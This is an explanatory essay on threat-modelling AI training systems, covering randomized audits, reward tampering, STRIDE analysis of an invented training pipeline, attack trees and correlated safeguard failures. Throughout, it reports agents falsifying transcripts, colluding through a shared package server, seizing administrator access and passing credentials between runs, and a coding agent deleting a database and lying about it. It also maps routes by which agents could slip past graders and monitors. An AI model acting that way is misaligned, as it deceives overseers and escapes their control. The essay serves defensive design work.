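Developers cannot closely examine every run, so they may prefer to audit a few at random and punish violations heavily. The economics of law enforcement supports this approach for people, because a larger penalty can make up for rarer inspections. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) examines whether it also works for AI agents. Fines for people are limited by what they can afford, but a developer can write almost any penalty into an agent's training objective.

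Gans and Holden find that rare audits deter every type of agent in their model under three conditions. Evidence of the violation has to survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must be unable to learn in advance whether it faces an audit, and the penalty has to be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward. In simplified form, the share of runs to audit is

audit rate > net gain from violating ÷ (chance that an audit finds the evidence × penalty).

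If the net gain from a violation is 1, an audit finds the evidence half the time and the penalty is 100, auditing just over 2 per cent of runs is enough to deter the violation. If the agent can erase the evidence completely, audits never find it, so neither more audits nor a larger penalty helps. As long as the agent loses less by erasing the evidence than it gains from the violation, the developer has to improve the evidence, make concealment harder or reduce the gain, for instance by giving the agent credit for stopping.

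More auditing can also mislead the developer. It deters some agents but gives those that still break the rules more reason to hide it, so the share of violators caught can fall as audits increase. If agents can find out which runs face an audit, harsher penalties cannot reduce the necessary audit rate below a certain minimum. A scheme with rare audits and severe penalties needs the least auditing, but it is also the most exposed to an agent that learns the schedule.

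On their reading of the July incident, the agents tried and failed to alter the evidence of the main violation, but the other two conditions did not hold. The worst outcome the agents expected was disqualification, and they would lose at most the credit for a task they could not solve anyway. This matches the cell of the table where only certain detection deters. The grader was also fixed in advance, which made it worth learning about.

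This diagnosis fits METR's findings, although some transcripts did contain false results. It is less clear whether large, rare penalties would work in training. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change how an agent ranks its options. A model learns from the scores of its own attempts, so if audits are rare, most of the violations it tries will go unpunished and training will reinforce them. Hochberg's point about false alarms also applies, because heavy penalties do harm when they fall on honest runs.

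A related proposal is to hide from the agent whether a task is real or a test. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* explores how this uncertainty could lead misaligned agents to reveal themselves in tests and to behave better in real work. The proposal works only as long as the agent cannot tell tests from real work.

### Drawing the agent's incentives

The incentive condition applies to one violation at a time. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out which parts of a system an agent might have a reason to alter. A square stands for a decision the agent makes, a diamond for the reward it tries to maximise (a utility node) and a circle for anything else that varies (a chance node). Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows into the squares show what the agent knows when it decides.

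For a coding task, the analyst might draw a square for the agent's edits, a circle for the finished program and a diamond for the score. The intended route to a reward runs

edits → program → score.

If the agent can also write to the grader's code, the analyst adds a circle for that code and a second route:

edits → grader's code → score.

An agent can gain reward by changing part of a system, such as the grader's code, only if that part lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward in the diagram. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) defines a directed path as one whose arrows all point the same way. If the grader's code is on such a path, the agent may have an incentive to change it, but the diagram cannot prove this. The file might, for example, contain a setting that the grader ignores.

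Some parts of the system affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, such as a debugging log that nobody else reads. The agent's only reason to influence that log is to make it more informative. If the grader also reads the log, its contents can affect the score through the grader, and the agent may gain by falsifying it.

Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to analyse reward tampering, which can take three forms. An agent can alter the reward function, as a model did by rewriting its reward code in the 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues. It can alter the feedback that trains the reward function, for example by influencing the people who provide it. Or it can leave the function unchanged and alter its inputs. The false command results in the July transcripts would have been input tampering if a grader had read them. Everitt and colleagues count feedback tampering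 as a way of altering the reward function, but it is worth listing separately in a threat model because it affects different assets, the reviewers and the data they produce.

A version of their grid of rocks and diamonds combines two of these forms. The reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. It has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, and the agent can switch each between −1 and +1 by standing on a particular square. Visiting the user corrects both settings. An agent that maximises the reward it receives avoids this correction, sets both to +1 and collects everything, although the user wanted only diamonds.

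The diagrams show actual causes, so they can miss incentives that arise from an agent's mistaken beliefs. A correct diagram of OpenAI's July evaluation would have had no arrow from the transcript to the score, and the test would therefore have found no incentive to tamper with the transcript. Yet the agents put great effort into falsifying it. An analyst should therefore draw a second diagram of the causal links the agent may believe exist, based on the benchmark's published description and the graders the agent encountered in earlier training.

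### Removing the incentive or blocking the way

Designers usually protect a reward process by isolating or encrypting it. Everitt and colleagues do not expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They would rather build agents that have nothing to gain from tampering.

In one design, the agent judges plans by its current reward function. It gains nothing by changing the function, because it does not count the rewards the altered function would give. But it may still have an incentive to protect its current function from correction. In the grid, it would avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. To prevent this, the agent can plan as if its current function would govern all its later choices, even though the user may change it. This agent neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds.

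Another design protects the user's feedback by having the agent pursue the reward function that the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless course of action. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating the user. To protect the inputs, designers can base the reward on the agent's estimate of the state of the world, because an agent that has covered its camera with pictures of diamonds can still estimate correctly that there are no diamonds there.

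These designs depend on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues concede may not fully hold in many settings. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others can see the reward function, for example, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. When the reward is based on the agent's beliefs, the reward function must also interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent can exploit the misreading. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues left it to later work to turn the designs into practical training methods.

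In a training run of the kind described earlier, the incentive to tamper remains because an altered grader still produces the score that updates the model. Developers so still need barriers, and SplitBench is evidence that good ones help. SplitBench runs the agent's work in a test environment and keeps the expected answers in a separate one, where a trusted program compares them with the results. Code that takes over the test environment can return false results, but it cannot see which results would pass.

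Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks to this arrangement. SplitBench gave the same verdict as the original graders on 98.7 per cent of attempts. Of 429 attacks written to test the converted tasks, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none. When agents that could read the grading code attacked the tasks, SplitBench rejected 75 per cent of their completed attempts. Most of the attempts it accepted exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench.

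These results support using barriers for today's agents. They do not refute Everitt and colleagues, who expect more capable agents to defeat the isolation that SplitBench relies on. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that agents have already escaped from containers, but assume that developers will keep fixing the bugs that allow this. They also exclude misuse of permitted services from their threat model, because a rule about which services an agent may contact does not control what the agent does there. The July message board ran on a package server that the agents had permission to use, so an analyst who adopted SplitBench's assumptions unchanged would omit that route.

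## Drawing the system and listing threats part by part

Security engineers usually draw a data flow diagram, which shows a system as outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows of data between them. They then ask a fixed set of questions about each part, so they cannot list threats to a part that the diagram omits. SplitBench's assumptions exclude the misuse of permitted services, and a diagram that leaves out those services has the same effect without anyone having decided to exclude them.

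### An invented training system

The training system here is invented and small enough to work through in full. It trains an agent to repair faulty programs. An outside company supplies the tasks, each with a reference answer. The agent works in a sandbox, sends commands to a running copy of the faulty program (the task target) and installs software from a package service that all the sandboxes share. When the agent finishes, a grader tests the repaired program, and a language model inside the grader judges how well the repair is written. A trainer uses the scores to update the agent's model. A monitor reads the transcripts and raises alerts for a human reviewer to read.

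Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006), all Microsoft engineers, set out the usual symbols. An outside party is a rectangle, a process is a circle, a store is a pair of parallel lines, a flow is a one-way arrow and a trust boundary is a dotted line. In the invented system, thirteen flows connect two outside parties (the task supplier and the human reviewer), six processes (the agent sandbox, task target, package service, grader, monitor and trainer) and four stores (tasks and answers, transcripts, rewards, and alerts).

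| Flow | From | To | Crosses a trust boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Task supplier | Tasks and answers | Yes |
| Assignment | Tasks and answers | Agent sandbox | Yes |
| Reference answers | Tasks and answers | Grader | No |
| Packages | Package service | Agent sandbox | Yes |
| Commands | Agent sandbox | Task target | No |
| Finished program | Task target | Grader | Yes |
| Run record | Agent sandbox | Transcripts | Yes |
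| Transcript copy | Transcripts | Monitor | No |
| Scores | Grader | Rewards | No |
| Reward batch | Rewards | Trainer | No |
| Updated model | Trainer | Agent sandbox | Yes |
| Warnings | Monitor | Alerts | No |
| Alert list | Alerts | Human reviewer | Yes |

The trust boundaries separate five areas. The supplier, the reviewer and the package service each have their own. The sandbox and the task target share an area because the agent can run commands in both. The grader, monitor, trainer and all four stores make up the developer's protected area. The agent's work enters that area only through the finished program and the run record, so these two flows deserve the closest attention.

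Hernan and colleagues give some rules for checking a drawing. One is that every store needs a writer and a reader, and all four stores here have both. Another is that data cannot move between a person and a disk without a program. Two arrows seem to break the second rule, because new tasks go straight from the supplier into a store and alerts go straight from a store to the reviewer. The drawing treats the supplier's upload program and the reviewer's alert viewer as parts of those outside parties, which keeps it simple but hides two programs that could fail.

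Another rule lets the team merge similar parts inside the same trust boundary. The drawing therefore has one sandbox, although a real training run may have thousands. This simplification later turns out to hide a threat.

The sandbox could also arguably be drawn as an outside party instead of a process. Hernan and colleagues redrew salespeople's laptops this way in their example of a system that collects sales figures, because an attacker can make a laptop do anything. The agent controls much of what happens in its sandbox, so the same reasoning could apply. The sandbox remains a process in the invented system because the developer also needs to ask what other agents could do to it.

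### Six threats and 93 questions

STRIDE is a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft. Each of its six threats is the loss of a property that a secure system should have. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) gives short definitions with examples from ordinary software. The table adapts them to the invented system.

| Threat | Property lost | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
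| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else | An easier program passes for the task target |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code | Someone alters a reference answer |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action when no evidence can settle the matter | Nobody can tell which agent changed a file |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Revealing information to someone with no right to it | An agent sees the reference answers |
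| Denial of service | Availability | Stopping or slowing a service | The monitor falls too far behind to read a run |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining abilities without permission | The agent's code gains the right to record scores |

Microsoft once asked its teams to find threats by brainstorming. Shostack writes in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that brainstorming may work for experts, but even they miss things and get different results each time. Many of the company's engineers were not experts, and he thought most had probably received no more than two hours of training in recent years. Microsoft therefore adopted STRIDE per element, a rule that gives each kind of part its own set of questions.

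All six threats apply to a process, but only spoofing and repudiation apply to an outside party. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores. If a store is a log, the team also asks about repudiation, because someone who deletes log entries can deny the actions those entries recorded. The transcripts and alerts are logs, so the count below includes repudiation for both.

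| Kind of part | Number | Questions for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Process | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Store | 4 | 3, plus 1 for each of the two logs | 14 |
| Flow | 13 | 3 | 39 |
| All parts | 25 | | 93 |

At five minutes a question, the team would need almost eight hours. Microsoft's diagrams typically had between 10 and 150 parts, so this is a small system.

The total number of questions depends on how the team draws the system, so it doesn't measure risk. Showing the upload program and the alert viewer separately would add two processes and two flows, and so 18 questions. Redrawing the sandbox as an outside party would remove four. The total is still useful for planning the work and checking that nobody has skipped a part.

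Shostack says the rule generalises from an unpublished analysis of past vulnerabilities and concentrates on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates. He makes "no claim of universal applicability" and expects other organisations to change the table. His own table also changed, and the later version in his 2014 book, which Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE* reproduces, has a question mark in the cell for repudiation and data stores.

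A training system differs most clearly from Microsoft's experience in its human reviewer. Under the rule, a team checks whether someone could impersonate the reviewer and whether the reviewer could deny a decision, but not whether an agent could mislead the reviewer or overwhelm them with alerts. Yet influencing the people who provide feedback is one of the three forms of reward tampering that Everitt and colleagues describe. A team that wants STRIDE to cover oversight should therefore add tampering and denial of service to the questions about the reviewer, which brings the total to 95.

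STRIDE has a considerable advantage over the incentive diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use, because teams can apply it without identifying an agent's motive. They consider tampering with every data store, including transcripts that no grader reads. Hernan and colleagues warn teams against relaxing just because they cannot imagine why anyone would want their data, and few teams would have imagined the July agents' reason for falsifying transcripts.

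### Ten of the answers

A question becomes useful when the team can name what is at stake and what would protect it. These ten answers cover every kind of part of the system.

| Part and threat | Asset | Possible harm | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task supplier: spoofing | Tasks and answers | An impostor delivers wrong answers and the model learns from them | The supplier signs each delivery and the developer checks the signature |
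| Human reviewer: repudiation | Record of decisions | Nobody can establish who dismissed an alert | Each reviewer has a personal account, and the alert viewer logs every decision |
| Package service: tampering | Software that the sandboxes install | One agent changes what other agents run | Sandboxes can read from the service but cannot write to it |
| Task target: spoofing | Program under repair | The grader tests an easier substitute | The grader applies the repair to a clean copy that it builds itself |
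| Grader: information disclosure | Reference answers | An agent submits the answer without doing the work | The developer keeps the answers in a separate environment from the agent's code |
| Grader: elevation of privilege | Rewards | Code written by the agent gains the grader's right to record scores | The grader runs that code under an account that cannot reach the rewards |
| Monitor: denial of service | Supervision of the run | A run earns a reward before the monitor has read it | The trainer waits for the monitor to finish |
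| Transcripts: repudiation | Evidence of past actions | Someone deletes entries, and nobody can prove what the agent did | A second copy accepts new entries but no changes |
| Run record: tampering | New transcript entries | The transcript contains false results | The program that runs the agent's commands stays out of the agent's reach |
| Rewards: tampering | Stored scores | The trainer reinforces the wrong behaviour | Only the grader can write to the store, and it signs each score |

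Two of these answers protect the transcripts in different ways. A copy that accepts no changes keeps old entries safe, but it would also preserve any false result written to it. Asking separately about the store and the flow into it makes the team consider both changes to old entries and false new ones.

The answer about the run record also reveals a flaw in the drawing. The drawing shows the sandbox as a single circle, but the sandbox includes the harness, which records the run and needs more protection than anything the agent controls. A trust boundary therefore runs through the circle. The team should draw the harness as a separate process and move it into the developer's protected area.

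A safeguard can work and still not fully address a threat. In Hernan and colleagues' sales system, one of two salespeople competing for a trip to Hawaii could submit a valid set of sales twice. The engineers had already asked about tampering with that flow, but they found this problem only when they consulted a prepared list of follow-up questions. The invented system has the same gap, because a correctly signed score could count twice or for the wrong run. Each score therefore needs a unique run number as well as a signature.

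Microsoft kept such follow-up questions in diagrams called threat trees, which teams could extend as they learned of new attacks. *Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014) arranges its trees by STRIDE threat and kind of system part. These prepared questions work only if somebody has met the problem before, and developers of training systems have much less accumulated experience than developers of ordinary software.

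The team also has to decide how much time to spend on flows that stay inside the protected area, such as the scores that pass from the grader to the rewards store. Hernan and colleagues say a strict theorist would ignore these flows, since the team trusts everything inside the boundary, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They sympathise with both views, and give more effort to the exposed flows but some to the rest. That seems right for a training system, because the team may have put the boundary in the wrong place. If the grader and the agent's code turn out to run on the same machine, the scores are much more exposed than the drawing shows.

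Hernan and colleagues report that STRIDE uncovered an overlooked design issue in nearly every case where teams at Microsoft used it. This favourable account comes from the method's developers and does not show how many issues STRIDE missed, which later researchers tried to measure.

### From single parts to interactions

Analysts can also apply STRIDE to interactions instead of parts, examining a sender, a flow and a receiver together. The invented system has 13 interactions, so asking about all six threats for each one would produce 78 questions.

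The run record illustrates the difference. A team going part by part asks whether someone could impersonate the sandbox, alter the record in transit or alter the stored transcript. Hernan and colleagues suggest dividing such questions among specialists, so three people might each answer one and report that their part is secure. If the team goes interaction by interaction instead, it asks how the transcript store can distinguish a genuine result from a false one, which is closer to what went wrong in July.

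Listing threats interaction by interaction is less suited to finding problems with a store that many parts use. Hernan and colleagues point out that a full database commonly either rejects new entries or overwrites old ones. In the alerts store, either response could hide misconduct. An analyst who examines the store as a whole is likely to ask what happens when it fills up, but may miss this when examining one sender at a time, by assuming that each sends a reasonable amount.

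A sensible compromise is to go through the parts first and then examine the seven flows that cross a trust boundary as interactions. Going part by part follows a simple rule and makes it easy to see what remains. Both approaches can still miss a threat that passes through three or more parts, because an interaction has only two ends.

Hernan and colleagues admit that they cannot show that a complete system resists spoofing, even if every component does. They add that threats often appear only when engineers combine systems, because the combination breaks assumptions that each system relied on. A package service that is adequate for engineers who are allowed to talk to one another can become a means of communication between agents that the developer wants to keep apart, as OpenAI's did in July.

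### Persuasion and badly set tasks

Suppose the agent makes a poor repair but describes it so convincingly in its comments that the language model in the grader awards a high score. The comments came from the agent, nobody altered them, and the agent had permission to write them. All six security properties are intact, but the score is wrong.

A team can fit some versions of this into STRIDE. If the grader mistakes the agent's comments for the developer's instructions, that is arguably spoofing or elevation of privilege. Hernan and colleagues classify the removal of a salesperson's system from a list as tampering, accept that it could equally be denial of service, and tell readers not to worry about the terminology. This is good advice for a threat the team has already noticed, but it is less helpful when none of the six STRIDE categories would have led the team to look for the threat.

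As a safeguard, the grader should be designed to rely on tests wherever tests can settle the question, and people should regularly compare the language model's judgements with their own. A team will probably think of this only if it adds its own question, such as "Could the work change the language model's judgement without being any better?"

STRIDE is even less suited to finding a badly set task. If the tests check only that a program no longer crashes, an agent can pass them by removing the feature that crashed. The supplier still delivered the right files, the grader compared them correctly and the trainer received a genuine score. STRIDE helps a team find ways a system could depart from its design, but here the design itself is at fault. The drawing shows where the reference answer goes, so checking it more carefully won't reveal that the answer is poor.

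Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI* (2021), try to bring such faults into the method by treating a system's requirements as an asset. They classify defective requirements as a threat to availability, and therefore as denial of service. This usefully puts requirements on the list, but the label describes the fault poorly, since nothing in the example stops working.

Removing the crashing feature is reward hacking without tampering, and the remedy is to review the tasks and their tests. STRIDE can still help with tampering, as long as nobody treats a finished list of threats as evidence that the tasks are sound.

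### Channels and services missing from the drawing

Because the team drew only one sandbox, the drawing cannot show that agents in two sandboxes could exchange messages through the package service. The rule about merging similar parts applies only inside a single trust boundary. If the developer wants to keep the agents apart, each sandbox needs its own boundary, and the team should not have merged them.

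The drawing also shows packages flowing in only one direction, because the developer intended the sandboxes only to download software. The question about tampering with the package service could lead the team to discover that the sandboxes can do more than that, but only if somebody checks what the service accepts instead of answering from memory of what it is for.

Drawing a second sandbox, with arrows for everything the service accepts, would make the threat much harder to overlook. Hernan and colleagues list a more general warning, "Beware of shared resources," among long-standing design principles. For a training system, this suggests drawing two sandboxes whenever they share any service.

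The drawing is also missing a flow out of the human reviewer. Without one, a reviewer who reads an alarming alert has no way to stop the run. None of the 93 STRIDE questions would reveal this, because they cover only the parts and flows already on the drawing.

Supporting services are especially easy to leave out, and Shostack's account of Microsoft suggests why. Small teams there were each responsible for particular features, and each naturally modelled its own. Microsoft's rules also required a threat model for "all new features and the product as a whole", and Shostack believes this wording encouraged teams to begin with the individual features. A team that builds graders could overlook a long-running package service in the same way, because the service is not a new feature and the team does not own it.

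Teams may also leave a service out on purpose. In the sales example, a designer might call the people who read the database "out of scope" because the customer never mentioned them. Hernan and colleagues say these readers are in scope for security. They are less strict about the salespeople's laptops, saying that threats to them probably belong partly to other projects. Every analysis has to stop somewhere, but someone should confirm that another team has covered whatever is left out.

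Comparing the drawing with the running system is a more reliable check than asking the team whether it has forgotten anything. In 2008, Shostack listed the automatic comparison of diagrams with code as an open research problem. A developer of a training system can do something simpler by recording every connection the sandboxes make and checking that the drawing has an arrow for each one. This would find a package service that is missing from the drawing, but not a channel that nobody has used yet.

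### Adaptations for AI

STRIDE classifies the threats to each part of a system without specifying who would carry them out, so a team can treat the agent as the attacker without changing the method. Most adaptations for AI instead describe how an outsider could attack or manipulate the model, which makes the agent a victim or an unwitting tool.

The version by Mauri and Damiani is the most useful for a training system, because it covers the data that training depends on. Its assets include labelled examples, the validation data that developers use to check a model during training, and the test cases they hold back. Mauri and Damiani point out that changing a single validation item may be enough to stop training too early. A team that used their list would be unlikely to forget the reference answers. However, they define integrity as protection from changes by "unauthorized third parties",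 which is a poor fit for an agent that the developer has deliberately brought into the system.

Their evidence comes from one industrial case, a European energy company that predicts equipment failures. Devices at the power stations sign their measurements, which makes false ones hard to add, but the signatures don't protect the labels, which the company attaches later. Similarly, signing a transcript doesn't protect against results that were already false when the harness signed them.

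Mauri and Damiani then rate the threats to the company's training data, giving tampering 4.4 out of 10 and spoofing 4.0. They use DREAD, a scoring system that they acknowledge can produce inconsistent results. Shostack had objected to DREAD years earlier because it made a judgement look like a calculation. The case shows that an analyst can apply the method to a real system, but there was no independent list of threats to check the result against.

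*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), an unrelated method of the same name, gives the six letters new meanings. It redefines tampering as poisoning data or models, and elevation of privilege as getting a model to ignore its safety training. These meanings suit a chatbot that faces hostile users, but they fit a training system less well, because an agent that edits a stored score has not directly poisoned the training data or the model. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say their method does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

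The researchers tested it on one chatbot with 50 hostile prompts, each sent three times. The prompts succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts at first and in 15 per cent after the researchers added defences. The drop is evidence that the defences helped this chatbot against these prompts, but the test does not show whether the threat list was complete or whether ordinary STRIDE would have led to the same defences.

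*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six threats and adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents. This category covers hidden instructions in the material an agent reads, unsafe use of tools and the subversion of a model's reasoning. The paper focuses on outside attackers, but the category would also help with the persuasive repair. In the invented system, the sandbox, the grader and the monitor each use a language model to read or act on text, so the category would add three questions, including one about subverting the grader's reasoning.

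ASTRIDE is also a tool that reads a system diagram and lists the threats automatically. Bandara and colleagues trained its models on about 1,200 artificially generated diagrams. They conclude that the tool greatly improves accuracy, but their evidence is training curves, which show signs of overfitting, and examples of output before and after training. They don't report recall or precision, so a developer cannot tell how many threats the tool would miss or falsely report.

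MAESTRO, a framework that the Cloud Security Alliance is developing, is meant to address threats that pass through several parts of a system. It divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the wider network of agents and services. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes a program that scans code and traces threats from one layer to another. In the paper's example, a user's message influences the model, the model chooses a tool, and the tool acts on a database. Several findings that looked minor on their own became serious once the program connected them.

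The program found nine threats in about three seconds in the example system, which had 24 assets and 169 data flows. Automation is appealing because applying the STRIDE rule by hand would have meant answering 507 questions about the flows alone. Leath and Huang, who built the program, do not say how many threats it missed. They model the attacker as an outsider who manipulates the agent through its inputs. The program works mainly on the first three layers and does not yet cover the infrastructure and observability layers, where a developer would expect to find the package service, the transcripts and the alerts.

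*Agentic AI* (2025), from the security organisation OWASP, comes closest to treating the agent itself as the attacker. Its 17 threats include misaligned and deceptive behaviour that arises "without direct malicious input". It also lists untraceable actions, compromised software supplies and the overloading of human reviewers, a threat that the STRIDE rule misses. To reduce that overload, OWASP proposes automating low-risk decisions and saving people's attention for the serious ones. In the invented system, this would make the reviewer more dependent on the monitor's judgement.

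The entry on misalignment is imprecise because its longer description covers both agents that go wrong by themselves and agents that attackers exploit through hidden instructions. Its safeguards include human approval of risky actions, logging and tests for deception. These are reasonable for a business agent, but the entry does not mention protecting a grader or a reward.

A shorter list from OWASP (2025), the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, ends with "rogue agents". Sotiropoulos (2026), who helped lead the work, describes such an agent in *Agentic Security* as an insider threat and advises developers to treat unusual behaviour accordingly. That is also the right way to model the agent in a training system. But the causes he gives are repeated manipulation, gradual drift and compromised components, and he does not mention a reward that the agent can increase by tampering. The security company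 PointGuard AI does include reward hacking among the common patterns in this category, and gives the example of an agent that deletes backups because its goal is to reduce costs.

More than 100 experts and practitioners contributed to the shorter list. Its organisers also collected incidents, and OWASP emphasises that the risks are not theoretical. For rogue agents, Sotiropoulos cites a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a production database and, according to the chief executive, "hid it and lied about it". Incidents like this justify including a threat, but they cannot show that a list is complete.

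*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of agent security to see how far researchers have tested the threats on such lists. It looks more closely at 22 studies that carried out attacks and published code, data or other materials. Most of this evidence concerns attacks on a single agent through its prompts, memory or tools. Less of it covers groups of agents, relations between agents and people, and threats that develop over a long time. The July incident involved all three, so the threats with the least experimental support may be the ones that matter most for a training system. Baek and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold beyond the studies they selected.

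They also propose recording, for each threat, the part affected, the trust boundary involved, the security property lost and the kind of system in which researchers tested the attack. This is more informative than a single STRIDE letter, and a team could easily add the first three to its answers. It still leaves out the order of events. A team with 93 good answers would know that an agent might write to the package service and that the grader might test a substitute program, but not whether the first could lead to the second.

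## Combining weaknesses into routes with attack trees

How much a weakness matters often depends on what other weaknesses the system has. If agents in the invented training system can write to the package service, no score changes until another program installs what they put there. If the grader installs software without checking it, this does no harm as long as only trusted engineers supply the software. A team that rates each weakness separately could reasonably call both minor, but together they let an agent choose the program that the grader uses to test the agent's work.

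An attack tree is a diagram of how weaknesses like these can combine to achieve an attacker's goal. That goal, called the root, is at the top. Each level below breaks a goal into smaller ones, down to the leaves, which the analyst does not break down further. According to the survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), the idea began as Weiss's "threat logic trees", and Schneier and others popularized it.

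*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. Under an OR node, any one alternative is enough, so a burglar can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Under an AND node, the burglar needs everything listed, so overhearing the combination requires both listening in and getting the owner to say it.

Analysts can also put a cost on each leaf. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest alternative, and an AND node costs the sum of its parts. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe an employee for $20,000. Raising the employee's salary might increase the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the burglar would switch to threats.

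### A tree for the invented system

The root of this tree is "a run receives credit it did not earn", which happens only if an unearned score reaches the trainer and supervision fails to stop it. Each leaf is a failed safeguard at a named part of the system. This suits a defender because the team can check each safeguard. Other analysts define leaves differently, and *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) notes that the literature disagrees on whether they are actions or subgoals.

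The tree also needs two arrows that were missing from the drawing. After the changes in the threat list, the grader builds its own clean copy of the faulty program, and the harness is out of the agent's reach. Both still have to get their software from somewhere. Suppose they install it from the package service, so that one arrow connects the service to the grader and the other connects it to the harness.

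- A run receives credit it did not earn (needs both)
  - An unearned score reaches the trainer (any one)
    - **A**: the agent's code can read the reference answers
    - **R**: the agent's code can write to the rewards store
    - The grader tests a substitute program (needs both)
      - **W**: sandboxes can write to the package service
      - **G**: the grader installs software from that service unchecked
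  - Supervision does not stop it (any one)
    - **T**: the trainer uses the score before the monitor has read the run
    - **M**: the monitor or the reviewer misses the misconduct in an accurate transcript
    - The transcript contains false results (needs both)
      - **W**: sandboxes can write to the package service
      - **H**: the harness installs software from that service unchecked

Written as a formula, the root is

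(A or R or (W and G)) and (T or M or (W and H)).

The seven failures can occur in 128 combinations, and 85 of these reach the root. Most of the 85 include failures that the agent does not need. Analysts therefore look for minimal routes, which are combinations that would no longer reach the root if any one failure were removed. This tree has nine minimal routes.

| | Trainer does not wait | Monitor or reviewer misses it | False transcript |
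|---|---|---|---|
| Answers readable | A, T | A, M | A, W, H |
| Rewards writable | R, T | R, M | R, W, H |
| Substitute program | W, G, T | W, G, M | W, G, H |

Making the package service read-only removes W, which closes the five of nine routes in the bottom row and right-hand column. Repairing any other leaf closes three. The four routes that remain without W each need A or R, so separating the answers and protecting the rewards store would close them without relying on the monitor.

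However, counting routes is a crude way to rank safeguards. The five routes through the package service each need three failures, while the other four need two. If every failure had an independent chance of 1 in 100, protecting the service would reduce the chance of reaching the root by only about 1 per cent, while separating the answers would roughly halve it. But the team can check whether the service accepts uploads. If it does, W is certain, and protecting the service reduces the overall chance by 55 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for any other single repair.

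A shared leaf can also make an attack appear to take longer than it does. Suppose that an agent needs six hours to defeat the protection on the package service, one hour each for G and H, and ten hours for any other leaf. Adding the hours level by level gives seven for the score and seven for supervision, a total of 14. The quickest route takes eight hours of work, because the agent has to open the service only once. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) explains this double counting and gives a method that avoids it. The paper also proves that finding the smallest successful set of leaves is NP-hard when branches share parts, so no known method is fast on every large tree.

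### Two safeguards and 1,200 attempts

Suppose that an agent has to get past two safeguards, and that each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, meaning that one is no more likely when the other occurs, both fail together in

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

of attempts. Over 1,200 separate attempts, roughly the number of agents on the July message board, the chance of at least one success is

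1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,200 ≈ 11%.

If both safeguards depend on one shared service and fail whenever it does, each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success instead of 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one success in 1,200 attempts is then over 99.99 per cent.

*SAGE* (2026) covers the cases in between. If a shared cause disables everything with probability γ, and the safeguards otherwise fail independently with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂, the chance that both fail is at most

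γ + ε₁ × ε₂.

With γ at 1 in 1,000 and each ε at 1 in 100, that limit is 0.0011 per attempt, or about 73 per cent over 1,200 attempts. A third safeguard as good as the other two would lower the 73 per cent only to 70 per cent, so the developer would do better to work on the shared cause.

The analysis so far assumes that each agent starts from nothing. If agents can share, one that gets past the first safeguard can leave the result, such as a credential, for another that gets past the second, so no single run has to beat both. Each safeguard is almost certain to fail against at least one of 1,200 agents, so agents that share are almost certain to get past both, even though the safeguards are fully independent.

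Agents at OpenAI divided the work in this way. In June, one agent gained administrator rights on the package server and another used them to create a lasting account. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI recommends independent, overlapping controls, arguing that a group of agents must then get around all of them "simultaneously". That is true only if an agent that gets past one control cannot leave its access for others to use. Credentials that expire with each run would help prevent this.

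One agent's complete success can also let all the others succeed. In the 11 per cent case, the average number of successful runs is 0.12 if each agent works alone, but about 136 if the first success lets all 1,200 agents through.

Attempts may be dependent even when agents never communicate, because they face the same system. If a service has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing on each attempt, an average of 12 in 1,200 attempts will succeed, and at least one success is nearly certain. If there is instead a 1 in 100 chance that somebody has misconfigured the service for everyone, the average is still 12, but there is a 99 per cent chance that no attempts succeed and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,200 do. An analyst who writes "1 in 100" on a leaf has to specify whether it applies to each attempt separately or to all of them together.

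### Measuring whether safeguards fail together

The chance that several safety techniques all fail together can depend heavily on how correlated their failures are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and in 10 per cent of cases if they were perfectly correlated.

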